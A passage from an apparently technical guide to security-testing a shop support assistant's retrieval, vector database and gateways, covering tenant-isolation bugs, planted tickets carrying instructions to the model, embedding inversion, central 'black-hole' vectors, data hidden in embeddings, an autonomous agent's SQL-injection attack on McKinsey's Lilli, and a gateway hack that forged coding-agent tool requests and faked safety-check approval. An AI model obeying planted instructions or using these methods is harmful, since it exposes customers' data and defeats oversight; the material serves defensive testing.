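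Old interfaces need their own tests. Chroma still offers version 1 of its API alongside version 2, and operators can't turn version 1 off. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) explains that the version 1 functions that work on collections pass an empty value to the permission check where the tenant's name should be. Replacing the built-in check with a stricter one would not help on this route, because the new check would have no tenant to compare.

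Scanners can also exaggerate this flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* notes that an attacker needs a login and can't use the flaw to run code. Red Hat's AI products include an affected version of Chroma, but they don't run its Python server as their default interface. A scanner that matches version numbers would still flag these products.

### Searching as A and as B

The central test is to query the database directly with customer A's login, then with customer B's. OWASP recommends this test to check that the permissions on chunks match those on the source documents.

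Suppose B's wiki contains a test page with an invented phrase, "the copper heron policy". The tester logs in as B and searches for the page's exact wording. The page should appear, which confirms that it was ingested and that the search can find it. The tester then runs the same search as A, and the page should not appear. The tester uses the exact wording because it brings the similarity close to 1. With a vaguer query, the page might be missing from A's results only because it ranked too low, and the tester could not tell whether permissions had blocked it.

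Testers also need to try the ways a database can retrieve a chunk without a similarity search. Chroma gives every collection a long identifier, which a request can use instead of the collection's name. HiddenLayer's *Cross-Tenant Data Access via IDOR in Collection Lookup* (2026) reports that in the Python server, a request that includes the identifier skips the tenant check, so any logged-in user who has the identifier of B's collection can read, change or delete its contents. ("IDOR" stands for insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which knowing an item's identifier is enough to get the item.) According to a comment in the code, there is no need to filter by database because the identifier already picks out a single collection. The identifier is enough to find the collection, but it doesn't establish whether the user has a right to access it.

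An attacker would first need the identifier, and guessing one is impractical. But identifiers tend to appear in logs and error messages, and someone who used to have legitimate access may have kept a copy. Testers can use A's login to try to open B's test collection by its identifier.

In June 2026, HiddenLayer's second advisory under the same title reported the same missing check in the Rust server. A month earlier, HiddenLayer had advised moving to that server to avoid CVE-2026-45829. The move is a clear improvement for an operator with one customer. For our operator, who has two competing shops on one database, it would shut out strangers, but keeping the shops apart would still require something other than Chroma, such as a separate server for each. Staying on an old version doesn't help either. Version 0.6.3, the most common in the TrendAI survey, predates the flaw that needs no login,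 but it is in the affected range for all three Python tenant flaws.

### Why a forbidden chunk is a failure even if the model ignores it

Suppose a search run on customer A's behalf returns customer B's refund policy, but the model declines to discuss it. OWASP still counts this as a failed test, because the data has already crossed the boundary meant to contain it. B's text has reached the software that answers A, and it may also be in the gateway's logs and the prompt sent to the model provider.

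The model's refusal is also unreliable. If it reveals a forbidden chunk in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The model may use the chunk without quoting it. For example, it might tell A's shopper that she has 14 days to return the kettle, which is B's rule, when A allows 30. Nobody reading the conversation would recognise the answer as a leak.

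### A customer filter that fails

Suppose the operator's software searches both shops' chunks together, takes the single best match, and only then removes anything that doesn't belong to A. As calculated earlier, the kettle question has a similarity of 0.99 to B's refund policy and 0.96 to A's.

1. The search returns B's refund policy, the best match overall.
2. The filter removes it, and nothing is left.
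3. The assistant tells the shopper that it has no information about refunds, although A's policy was in second place.
4. Shop A complains. A developer adds a rule that if the filter leaves nothing, the assistant should use the search results as they were.
5. The next shopper who asks about a refund gets an answer based on B's policy.

If step 1 had fetched two results, A's policy would have passed the filter and the problem would have been hidden. The problem would return as soon as B had two pages that matched better than A's policy. Applying the filter first removes the problem because the search then considers only A's chunks, and A's policy ranks first with a score of 0.96.

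Even without the developer's rule, a late filter can reveal that other customers have matching text. If the software always fetches ten chunks and the chat window lists six sources, the shopper can infer that the other four belonged to someone else. By varying the question, she might learn which subjects B has written about.

The filter can also fail when the software builds it from input the user controls. Suppose the shopper's browser sends the shop's name with each question, and the software copies that name into the filter. A shopper at A could change the name to B's and receive B's refund policy. Testers check for this by keeping A's login token and changing only the shop's name. The software passes if it ignores the changed name and takes the shop from the token, which the shopper can't alter without making it invalid.

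Checking that the name looks plausible is not enough, because it may still contain characters that the database treats as part of the query. A filter meant to select only A's records can then select everyone's. Spring AI, a framework for adding AI features to Java programs, had two flaws of this kind, and Spring published advisories for both on 17 March 2026.

The first advisory, Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), covers filters written in JSONPath, a language for selecting items from structured data. Spring AI added the user's value to the query without neutralising special characters, so a logged-in user could get past filters that were supposed to separate tenants or roles. The second, Spring's *CVE-2026-22730* (2026), describes a similar flaw in the filters for the MariaDB database, where an attacker could also run their own SQL commands and possibly change or delete data. SecureLayer7,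 a firm that sells security testing, found both flaws. In the MariaDB case, its analysis tool detected that the code put quotation marks around each value but did not neutralise special characters inside it.

Versions 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 of Spring AI fix both flaws. An application was at risk only if it put users' values into these filters, so a tester who finds an affected version still has to trace where the values come from. The tester can then add harmless punctuation to each value on a copy of the system and compare the results. A database error or a different set of chunks suggests that the software is treating the value as part of the query.

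### Deleted pages and revoked access

When an employee deletes a page from A's wiki, its chunks stay in the vector database, and the assistant goes on quoting them, until a program detects the deletion and removes them. Restricting a page has the same problem, because the labels on its chunks may still describe the old permissions. OWASP advises testers to confirm that a deletion, correction or restriction reaches both the index and any cache, a store of recent results that the software keeps for speed.

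A tester can add a marked page to the wiki, check that a search finds it, delete it and note the time. The tester then repeats the same search, both directly in the database and through the assistant, until neither returns the page. Using the same wording matters because a cache may return the old answer to a repeated question, while a reworded one would trigger a new search. The tester reports how long the page took to disappear from both, and the operator can compare that time with what it has promised its customers.

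To test revoked access, the tester logs in as a member of A's staff, keeps the session open, and asks the operator to close the account. The next search should fail. The tester also tries any database key that the account could see, because closing one person's account doesn't disable a shared key.

Deleting a collection may not erase its data right away. The Rust code that HiddenLayer quotes looks for collections whose "deleted" flag is false, which implies that a deleted collection can stay in storage with the flag set to true. This is common practice and helps operators undo mistakes, but someone with a copy of the storage might still read the text, so testers need to ask when the operator purges it.

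Restoring a backup can also bring back deleted data. If the operator backs up the database on Monday, deletes B's chunks on Tuesday when B closes its account, and restores the backup on Friday, B's chunks return. Testers can rehearse this on an isolated machine with a marked page. The operator passes if its procedure reapplies Tuesday's deletion before the restored database answers any searches. Testers can also check who can read the backup files, since the database's permissions don't protect the text inside them.

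Some of these failures come from the database software itself. In *Toward Understanding Bugs in Vector Database Management Systems*, Xie, Hou and colleagues (2025) identify a fault in which a change to the data doesn't reach the index, so searches return out-of-date entries. They therefore recommend that tests of vector databases cover updates and deletions. They also describe a case where Milvus failed to restore its data after a crash, so a rehearsal should also check that the good chunks come back.

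### Faults that need no attacker

Xie and colleagues collected 1,671 bug-fix pull requests (proposed code changes) from 15 open-source vector databases, including Chroma and Milvus. They read each one and discarded those that weren't about bugs, which left 1,463 confirmed bugs.

| Symptom | Share of bugs |
|---|---|
| Functional failure, such as wrong or missing search results | 57.3% |
| Crash | 15.1% |
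| Failure to install or start | 10.2% |
| Faulty logs or documentation | 10.1% |
| Poor performance | 7.3% |

Nearly half of the bugs, 711, were in query handling. Some of these made filters wrongly include or exclude chunks. A filter that includes the wrong chunk can show B's page to A's shopper even if nobody attacks the system. Permission bugs in the interface between users and the database were much rarer. Xie and colleagues put them at 25.6% of a group of 125 bugs, or 32 bugs, which is about 2% of the total.

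That 2% covers only bugs that developers had recognised and fixed, so it doesn't show how often permissions fail in practice. It leaves out unfixed flaws and deliberate choices, such as the missing tenant check in Chroma's Python server. The sample is also uneven, because Milvus and Vespa had so many pull requests that the researchers took only the most recent 412 from each, all from the second half of 2024.

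Functional failures can also produce a false pass in a security test. Many vector databases save time with approximate search, which examines only the part of the index likely to contain the best matches. If a search as A doesn't return B's test page, the filter may have blocked the page or the search may have missed it. A missed page could appear later after a small change to the index. A miss is less likely if the same search returns the page when run as B immediately before and after the search as A. If B's search misses its own page even occasionally, the tester needs to repeat both searches many times before reporting that the filter works.

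## What can an attacker plant in, or recover from, stored embeddings?

A shopper can add text to the vector database by opening a ticket, even if every database login has the right permissions. Someone with a stolen backup can try to turn the stored embeddings back into text. These attacks require different access, and a test is realistic only if testers start with access a real attacker could get.

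| Attack | Access it requires | Who might have it at the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a misleading passage | Adding a document | Any shopper, through a ticket |
| Reconstruct text from embeddings | A copy of the vectors and, usually, use of the same embedding model | Someone with a stolen backup or database key |
| Plant vectors that match most questions | Writing vectors directly, or supplying a ready-made dataset | Someone with the import program's login, or the dataset's publisher |
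| Hide data inside embeddings | Altering vectors during ingestion and reading them later | An engineer who runs the import program |

### Planting a passage in an ordinary document

A planted passage can change an answer only if the search retrieves it for a question somebody asks and the model then repeats its claim or follows its instruction. A ticket claiming that A accepts returns for a year has no effect if it ranks fortieth, too low to be retrieved, nor does a top-ranked ticket that only complains about a kettle.

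An attacker can meet the first condition by writing the ticket in the words shoppers are likely to use. The second condition requires a false statement or an instruction that fits the subject. If the search retrieves the ticket for 60% of refund questions, and the model repeats the false claim in 20% of those cases, the attack changes 12% of the answers to refund questions (0.6 × 0.2).

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that earlier poisoning attacks on RAG systems depended on knowing users' questions in advance, which is difficult in practice. Such an attack seems easier to aim at a shop's assistant, where anyone can guess that people will ask about refunds and delivery, than at a company's internal assistant.

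OWASP advises testers to introduce documents through the access an attacker would realistically have, such as a wiki edit, an upload to a shared drive or a comment on a ticket. They then check whether the results and answers shift measurably, for example by asking the same 50 questions before and after adding the document. If the questions and the planted document's false claim concern an invented product, the test is unlikely to mislead a real shopper.

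### Why testers plant a document in stages

If a planted passage has no effect, a tester who reads only the final answer can't tell why. OWASP therefore recommends sending the test document through the real ingestion process and confirming that the search retrieves it before testing whether the model acts on it. Pasting the text into a prompt would skip ingestion and retrieval.

1. **Ingest.** The tester opens a ticket through the public form. It contains a harmless instruction to end the reply with an invented word. The tester then looks for the ticket's chunks in the database.
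2. **Retrieve.** The tester asks a question that a shopper might ask and checks the logs to see whether the search returned the marked chunk and whether the software put it in the prompt.
3. **Obey.** The tester looks for the invented word in the reply.

If the word never appears, the records from the earlier stages show where the attack stopped.

| What the tester finds | Where the attack stopped | What to examine next |
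|---|---|---|
| The database has no marked chunk | Ingestion | Whether the import program rejected the ticket or hasn't reached it yet |
| The database has the chunk, but the search doesn't return it | Retrieval | Whether a filter blocked it or it simply ranked too low |
| The search returns the chunk, but the prompt doesn't contain it | Prompt assembly | Whether the software removed it on purpose or ran out of room |
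| The prompt contains the chunk, but the reply lacks the word | The model | How often the model obeys over repeated attempts |

Suppose the search retrieves the marked chunk for 30 of 50 questions, and the model follows the chunk's instruction in 6 of those 30 cases. The operator then changes how it splits documents, and none of the next 50 replies follows the instruction. If the search no longer retrieves the chunk at all, the model may be as vulnerable as before, and a ticket with better wording could bring the problem back. If the search still retrieves the chunk 30 times, there is some evidence that the model now resists this instruction.

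OWASP also recommends planting text in documents unlikely to rank first. Many systems combine embeddings with keyword search, or use a second model to reorder the results, and either can bring up a chunk the tester didn't expect. An untested ingestion route belongs in the report as a finding, since its safety is only an assumption.

### Forged sources and dates

The software may use a chunk's labels, such as its source, author and date, to rank results. The model may also give more weight to a chunk marked "staff wiki" than to one marked "customer ticket". OWASP advises testers to forge the labels and check whether the system then treats the chunk as more trustworthy.

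For example, suppose the operator adds 0.05 to the similarity score of any document less than 30 days old, so that new policies outrank old ones. A's refund policy, written last year, scores 0.96. An attacker attaches an old-looking PDF to a ticket, and one of its chunks scores 0.93. If the import program takes the date from the file, the attacker can set that date to yesterday. The chunk then scores 0.98 and outranks the policy.

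A tester can submit the same false claim about an invented product in four versions, with accurate source and date labels, with a forged source, with a forged date, and with both forged. The tester removes each version before adding the next so that they don't affect each other's rank. If the forged date raises the chunk's rank, the fault is in retrieval. If the rank stays the same but the model repeats the claim more often, the forged label is influencing the model's answer. The system passes if the import program ignores the labels inside the file and makes its own record of the document's route and arrival time.

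Showing a source beside each answer is a weaker safeguard. Li and colleagues cite work by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) in which malicious texts with invented but plausible sources passed checks on their origin.

### Recovering text from a stolen copy

Many vector databases store the original text beside each embedding, so reconstructing text from embeddings matters mainly when an attacker has only the embeddings. This can happen if the operator deleted the text, encrypted it separately or sends only embeddings to a hosted database.

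Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that deleting the text may not be enough. Their method, Vec2Text, assumes that the attacker has an embedding e and can send texts to φ, the embedding model that produced it. The aim is to find

x̂ = the text x for which the cosine similarity of φ(x) and e is highest

Nobody could try every possible text, so the method makes a guess and improves it.

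1. The attacker embeds millions of public texts and trains a language model to produce each text from its embedding.
2. The trained model makes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen embedding.
4. A second trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 to bring the guess's embedding closer to the stolen one.

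On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with an open model called GTR-base, the first guess never matched the original text exactly. After 50 rounds, 41% of the guesses matched exactly, rising to 92% when the method kept several candidates in each round. With an OpenAI model of that time, the best exact-match rate was 61% for passages of about 32 tokens and 8% for passages of about 81.

The rate of exact matches understates how much information leaks. In a test on 32-token extracts from clinical notes, Vec2Text recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly but 89% of the full names, which were invented names that other researchers had inserted. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports a replication of the main experiments. After one correction, the word-overlap score was 79 out of 100 for GTR-base (80 in the original) and 71 for the OpenAI model (77 in the original). The effect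 therefore seems real, though slightly weaker for the OpenAI model.

More recent embedding models are also vulnerable. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained versions of Vec2Text for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested 800 English texts of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, and allowed up to five corrections. The table gives the share they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

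| Kind of text | OpenAI | Mistral | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related requests | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General requests | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased general requests | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five GPUs, which a determined attacker could afford. More corrections or a wider search might raise these recovery rates. But many health requests may have begun with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can guess with little help. Elaasar and Lopes didn't run a comparison without the real embedding, so it's unclear how much of the recovered text came from guessing. They also didn't measure how often the attack recovered names or numbers, which would matter most in a support ticket.

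### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

An attacker who has only the vectors can't carry out step 3 above. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial workaround called vec2vec, which learns to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without needing any text that both models have embedded. It relies on the distances between texts following a similar pattern across models, even though the models assign quite different numbers to the same text.

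One network is trained to translate the vectors, while a second is trained to distinguish the translations from real vectors of the known model. The translations must also preserve distances between texts, and a vector translated into the known model's space and back must end up close to the original. The attacker can then apply a reconstruction method built for ordinary embeddings to the translated vectors.

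For some pairs of models, this revealed information about up to 80% of 50 emails from the energy company Enron. That is much less serious than recovering 80% of them exactly, because GPT-4o judged only whether each output revealed anything about the email. An output could count if it showed only that the email was about an expense report. The method also requires many vectors from the unknown model. In a test with one pair of models, the correct text's vector was the closest of 8,192 to the translation 92% of the time after training on a million of these vectors, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000.

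Other attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two, ALGEN and Zero2Text. ALGEN uses a small number of leaked vectors to align the victim's embedding space with the attacker's. Zero2Text uses a ready-made language model to propose sentences and needs no prior training. Both require the attacker to query the victim's embedding model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an attack that uses related chunks together, exploiting links in meaning between several search results.

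An attacker may be able to identify the embedding model. Its name may appear in a configuration file in the same backup, and the length of the vectors narrows the possibilities.

### What to try on a copied backup

The operator can add invented tickets of several lengths to the database before making the backup. The tester then works on an isolated copy.

1. Search the whole backup, including labels and logs, for readable text.
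2. Look for the embedding model's name and any key that would let an attacker use it.
3. Run a reconstruction method on the invented tickets, and count the names, order numbers and email addresses recovered as well as the exact matches.
4. Repeat the attempt with each ticket paired with another ticket's embedding, to see how much the method gets right by guessing.

Using invented tickets also keeps customers' details from reaching an outside provider, if the embedding model belongs to one. Each correction sends that provider a guess at the ticket's text, and a good guess at a real ticket would contain those details.

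How much text a tester can recover depends on the length of the operator's chunks. A 512-character chunk is roughly 128 English tokens, far longer than the texts in the most successful experiments, so a tester might recover some names but not the whole chunk.

### Protecting embeddings without spoiling the search

Adding random noise to each embedding makes reconstruction harder but also disturbs the ranking of search results. Morris and colleagues report one setting at which search quality fell by only 2% while the reconstruction score fell to 13% of its original value. They suggest noise only as a defence against naive attackers, since better-informed attackers could train on noisy embeddings.

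Operators can't simply copy the noise levels in the paper, because it reports that large effect on reconstruction at a level of 0.01 and a smaller one at 0.1. If λ is the typical noise added to each of d numbers, the total noise has a length of about λ√d. With GTR-base's 768 numbers, a level of 0.01 gives a length of 0.28, while 0.1 gives 2.8, nearly three times the length of an embedding scaled to length 1. The 0.1 level is therefore probably a misprint.

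Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, found a similar drop in search accuracy while studying a different attack. With noise of 0.01 added to 3,072-dimensional OpenAI embeddings, the right chunk ranked first for 80.4% of paraphrased questions, down from 82.8%.

Multiplying every embedding by a secret number preserves the ranking by cosine similarity but gives no protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can remove the effect of the secret number by scaling each vector to length 1. For example, if the secret number is 7, the kettle question's embedding (4, 3) becomes (28, 21). Dividing that by its length, 35, gives (0.8, 0.6), the same result as dividing the original by its length, 5.

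The safest course is to give embeddings the same access controls and deletion dates as their source text, which does not reduce search quality.

### Vectors that match almost every question

A shopper who opens a ticket chooses its words and the embedding model computes the vector, but someone who can write vectors directly can choose any numbers and attach any text to them. Li and colleagues found that the best places for such an attacker to put vectors are near the centre of the collection or of its clusters. They call this the Black-Hole Attack.

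Suppose four chunks on unrelated subjects have the embeddings (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0. An attacker plants the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), which points towards their centre and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to each of them.

| Question's embedding | Similarity to the first chunk | Similarity to the planted vector |
|---|---|---|
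| (2, 1, 1, 1), loosely about the first subject | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| (5, 1, 1, 1), closely about the first subject | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The planted vector ranks above the other stored texts for a loose question but not for a precise one. In real collections, the attack was also weaker when a question had many close matches among the stored texts.

The centre is more likely to be a chunk's nearest neighbour when embeddings have many dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 numbers, each varying independently with a variance of 1. The squared distance from a chunk to the centre is about 1,000 on average, and the squared distance between two chunks is about 2,000. Another chunk is therefore typically √2, or 1.4, times as far away as the centre. With only a few dimensions, some chunks will be much closer than average by chance, but with 1,000, nearly all the distances are close to the average, so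 few chunks are closer than the centre. In simulations, the centre was almost never the nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions and almost always was with 1,000.

Real collections cover many subjects, and vectors planted near a single centre can't be retrieved for questions about all of them. Li and colleagues therefore divided each collection into more than 3,000 clusters and planted vectors near the centre of each cluster, which made the collection 1% larger. They tested three embedding models on 3,000 questions per run.

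| Collection | Searches with a planted vector in the top ten | Share of top-ten places taken |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 90–94% | 68–77% |
| Natural Questions | 70–80% | 47–58% |
| MS MARCO | 46–72% | 30–55% |

These figures are for exact search, and approximate search gave similar results. In the middle column, a search counts as a success even if the planted vector came tenth and had no effect on the answer. In a separate test of a complete question-answering system, the score for correct answers fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on HotpotQA and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another collection, MuSiQue.

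The access required limits who could do this. In a collection of a million chunks, 1% means 10,000 planted vectors. An attacker who has exported the whole collection can calculate the centres exactly, but on HotpotQA a tenth of the collection was enough to take 62% of the top-ten places. An attacker who can't read the database but knows its embedding model can use public questions to estimate where users' questions will fall. This version took more than 30% of the places in 10 of 14 collections, but did poorly in the other four, where questions and documents had similar embeddings. All three routes require permission to write vectors. An attacker without that permission could publish a poisoned dataset with ready-made embeddings and wait for someone to import it.

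A tester first checks whether any user account can submit its own vectors and whether the operator has imported embeddings from outside. If either is true, the tester can plant marked vectors at the cluster centres of an isolated copy of the database and count how often realistic questions retrieve them.

### What it costs to remove them

Li and colleagues tried three ways of adjusting embeddings so that central vectors match fewer questions. They also tried removing vectors that turn up suspiciously often. To find these, they searched with a small sample of stored vectors and removed any vector that appeared more than twice as often as the median. Recall here is the share of correct results that a search still returns.

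| Defence | Top-ten places still taken | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale each embedding's numbers to a common mean and spread | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| Subtract the collection's average and rescale to length 1 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
| Apply noHub, a method that spreads embeddings out | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| Remove vectors that appear too often | 2–7% | 95–96% |

The last method has the best figures in the table, but they assume that the attacker used the stored vectors to find the centres. When the attacker used public questions instead, the method only reduced the planted vectors' share of places on HotpotQA from 93% to 92%. The sample came from stored documents, so it rarely fell near vectors the attacker had placed among questions. Searching with a sample of users' real questions might work better, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

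Re-embedding the collection from its source documents removes the planted vectors. Li and colleagues consider re-embedding too expensive to do often, which may be true for very large collections but not for our two shops. At the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote, embedding 50,000 tickets of 70 tokens would cost about 35 cents. The operator needs to re-embed from the wiki and the ticket queue, because the text in the database may include whatever the attacker attached to the planted vectors.

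A check that takes less work is to re-embed a sample of chunks and compare the new vectors with the stored ones. A vector that an attacker placed at a cluster's centre is unlikely to match the new embedding of its text.

### Data hidden inside embeddings

An employee might also use the vector database to smuggle data out of a company. Wanger considers an engineer who can alter embeddings during ingestion and read the backups. The company scans outgoing documents for confidential text but doesn't inspect the numbers in its vectors. The engineer hides data in those numbers, and an accomplice extracts it from a copy of the backup.

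One method hides data by rotating pairs of numbers in an embedding. If a pair in the original embedding is (4, 3), a quarter turn changes it to (−3, 4) without changing its length. With four possible turns, each pair can carry two bits. Wanger used 1,024 possible angles, so each pair carried ten bits, and an embedding with 3,072 numbers could hold 1,920 bytes. To read the angles, the accomplice needs the original embedding, which can be available if the attackers wrote the documents themselves.

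Filling an embedding this way ruins it for search, so an attacker has to use fewer pairs. Wanger trained standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings and tested them on altered ones. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Hidden data per vector | Similarity to the original | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 256 bytes | 0.86 | 0.90 |
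| 512 bytes | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1,920 bytes | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The table shows the better detector's results on OpenAI embeddings, from only 27 training vectors and 41 test vectors. With 6,705 training vectors from a medical collection and a different embedding model, the same detector scored 0.89 at 64 bytes. A large operator might therefore do better than the table suggests. Very small rotations escaped detection with every model and collection that Wanger tried, but they carry much less data. Even 64 bytes per vector could add up to 3.2 megabytes across 50,000 vectors.

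An attacker who knows the detector can also adjust the vectors to look normal. In one test, the adjusted vectors were almost identical to the originals, and the detection score fell to 0, meaning the detector rated them less suspicious than clean ones. Wanger didn't show that the adjusted vectors could still carry hidden data.

In his proposed defence, VectorPin, the ingestion service signs a record for each vector as soon as the embedding model produces it. The record contains fingerprints of the source text and the vector, along with the model's name. Software that later reads the vector recalculates the fingerprints, and the check fails if any number in the vector has changed. Signing doesn't change the vector, so search results stay the same. Wanger works for ThirdKey and hopes database companies will adopt VectorPin, so he has an interest in making the threat look serious, but he also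 sets out what the check misses.

An attacker who has the signing key, or who can alter a vector before the service signs it, gets a valid signature. The engineer in Wanger's example has access to ingestion, so the operator would need to keep signing out of that engineer's control. An attacker can also move a vector and its valid signature from one record to another unless the signed data identifies the tenant and chunk.

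A tester can check this on a copy by changing one number in a stored vector, then moving one of A's signed chunks into B's collection. The software should reject both changes. It will still accept a misleading ticket from a shopper, because the service signs an accurate embedding of whatever the shopper wrote.

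## How are model APIs, gateways and serving software tested?

Model APIs, gateways and inference servers are web services, so most of the tests come from ordinary web security. When a shopper asks about a broken kettle, the question first reaches the operator's public API. The gateway then forwards the assembled prompt to an outside model provider, and the operator's own inference server computes the embeddings. A failure in these services can do more harm than one on an ordinary website, because they hold the assistant's instructions, the keys to paid models and the text of customers' conversations.

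### The public API

Testers start by listing every endpoint, or address where the API accepts a particular kind of request. The documentation lists some endpoints, and testers find the rest in the code and the chat window's traffic. Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools, advises checking for undocumented routes that bypass the usual login and permission checks. Testers then send harmless requests to each endpoint from test accounts.

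| Check | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Repeat each request with no login token, then with an expired one | The API does anything except refuse |
| Authorisation for an object | As one test shopper, ask for another test shopper's conversation by its number | The conversation appears |
| Authorisation for a function | As a shopper, call a function meant for staff, such as raising the refund limit | The limit changes, even if the reply is an error message |
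| Input handling | On a copy, add harmless punctuation to each value and each field name | A database error, or a reply that repeats part of a query |
| Logs | Look for all these requests in the logs | Refused requests are missing, or a login token appears in full |

An API can reject every request from users who aren't logged in and still fail the two authorisation tests. SC Media's *AI bug bounty program yields 34 flaws in open-source tools* describes a 2024 example in Lunary, a toolkit for chatbot developers. A logged-in user who knew someone else's user ID could substitute it for their own in a request and view or delete that person's record.

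### McKinsey's Lilli

More than 43,000 employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use its internal assistant, Lilli, to search the firm's research and analyse documents. On 28 February 2026, a startup called CodeWall attacked Lilli with an autonomous AI agent. The account below comes from CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which ends by advertising the same agent to potential customers.

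1. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, 22 of which required no login.
2. One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database. It accepted JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A search at our shop might pair the name "query" with the value "broken kettle".
3. The server passed the values to the database as parameters, the standard protection against SQL injection. But it pasted the field names straight into the SQL command.
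4. The agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated the field names. Over 15 further attempts it used those messages to work out the shape of the query, until live data came back.

Parameters protect values, but databases generally don't accept them for column names. A developer who needs variable names has to check each one against a fixed list. Kiledjian (2026) points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* that most security tools also concentrate on values. ZAP, a widely used open-source web scanner, missed the flaw when CodeWall ran it against Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years, while his agent needed two hours and $20 of model use.

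According to CodeWall, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts, 728,000 files and 3.68 million chunks of McKinsey's research. It also read individual employees' search histories by combining the injection with an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of flaw as Lunary's.

The same database held Lilli's system prompts, and the injection allowed writing as well as reading. CodeWall doesn't claim to have changed a prompt, but an attacker could have done so with one request. Suppose the support assistant's instructions tell it to refer refunds above £50 to a member of staff, and an attacker changes the figure to £5,000. The altered instruction would apply to every conversation, whereas a planted ticket works only when the search retrieves it. The change involves no new code, so a review of code changes wouldn't catch it.

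CodeWall says such a change "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some organisations log database changes and keep old versions of their prompts. A tester can check by trying to change a marked line on a copy, using the API's database login. The attempt should fail, since the API only needs to read its instructions. If it succeeds, the tester then checks whether anyone receives an alert.

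McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the flaw within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

Kiledjian thinks the flaw is probably real but that CodeWall claimed more access than it had shown. The article doesn't clearly separate what the agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied, and the large figures might be row counts from the database's statistics. According to SmarterX, a source close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had accessed only the names of the 728,000 files, and that the files themselves were stored elsewhere. McKinsey's statement covers client data but doesn't mention employees' accounts or the prompts. The two companies' accounts are therefore compatible.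 McKinsey's confirmation is good evidence of a serious flaw, but the public evidence doesn't establish how much the agent read.

There is more disagreement about whether CodeWall had permission. Price told The Stack that CodeWall had followed McKinsey's responsible disclosure policy, which in its view "counts as explicit authorization to test within their guidelines". He added that McKinsey's staff had corrected the article and agreed the publication date, though this later cooperation doesn't establish what McKinsey had permitted before the test. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live systems, and that such a policy isn't blanket permission to go through a production database. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* also calls the policy's coverage debatable.

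### Making a server send a request

In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chooses. The request can reach machines on the private network that the attacker can't reach directly, and it may carry the server's credentials. Any feature that fetches a web page, image or file for a user may be vulnerable.

Zafran Security found a flaw of this kind in Chainlit, an open-source framework for building chatbots, along with another that exposed files. The Hacker News explains how an attacker could combine the two.

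1. A logged-in user alters a request so that Chainlit copies a file from the server into the user's session. One such file lists the program's environment variables, which may include API keys and internal file paths.
2. The user makes Chainlit fetch an internal address and store the response. This flaw exists only if Chainlit uses a particular storage option, SQLAlchemy.
3. If the server runs on Amazon's cloud with the older version of its metadata service, one such address returns credentials for the server's cloud role. The user can then try to move to other systems.

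Zafran reported the flaws on 23 November 2025, and Chainlit fixed both in version 2.9.4 a month later. The report became public in January 2026.

A tester can check for this combination by putting one invented phrase in a file on an isolated copy of the server and another on a web page that only the copy can reach. The copy fails if either phrase appears in the tester's session. It also fails if the page's log shows a visit from the copy, even if the tester never sees the response. Operators can limit the damage by moving to the newer metadata service, which requires a session token that a simple forged request usually can't obtain.

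### Why a gateway concentrates risk

LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway. It holds keys, forwards prompts, manages users' permissions and tracks spending, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

An attacker who controls the gateway can read prompts, run up bills with several providers at once, and rewrite the model's replies. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway. According to The Hacker News (2026), Obsidian then installed a small piece of code that ran on every request and didn't appear on the administrator's screen. The code replaced a reply to a coding agent with a forged request to use a tool, and altered the safety check's information so that the action looked approved.

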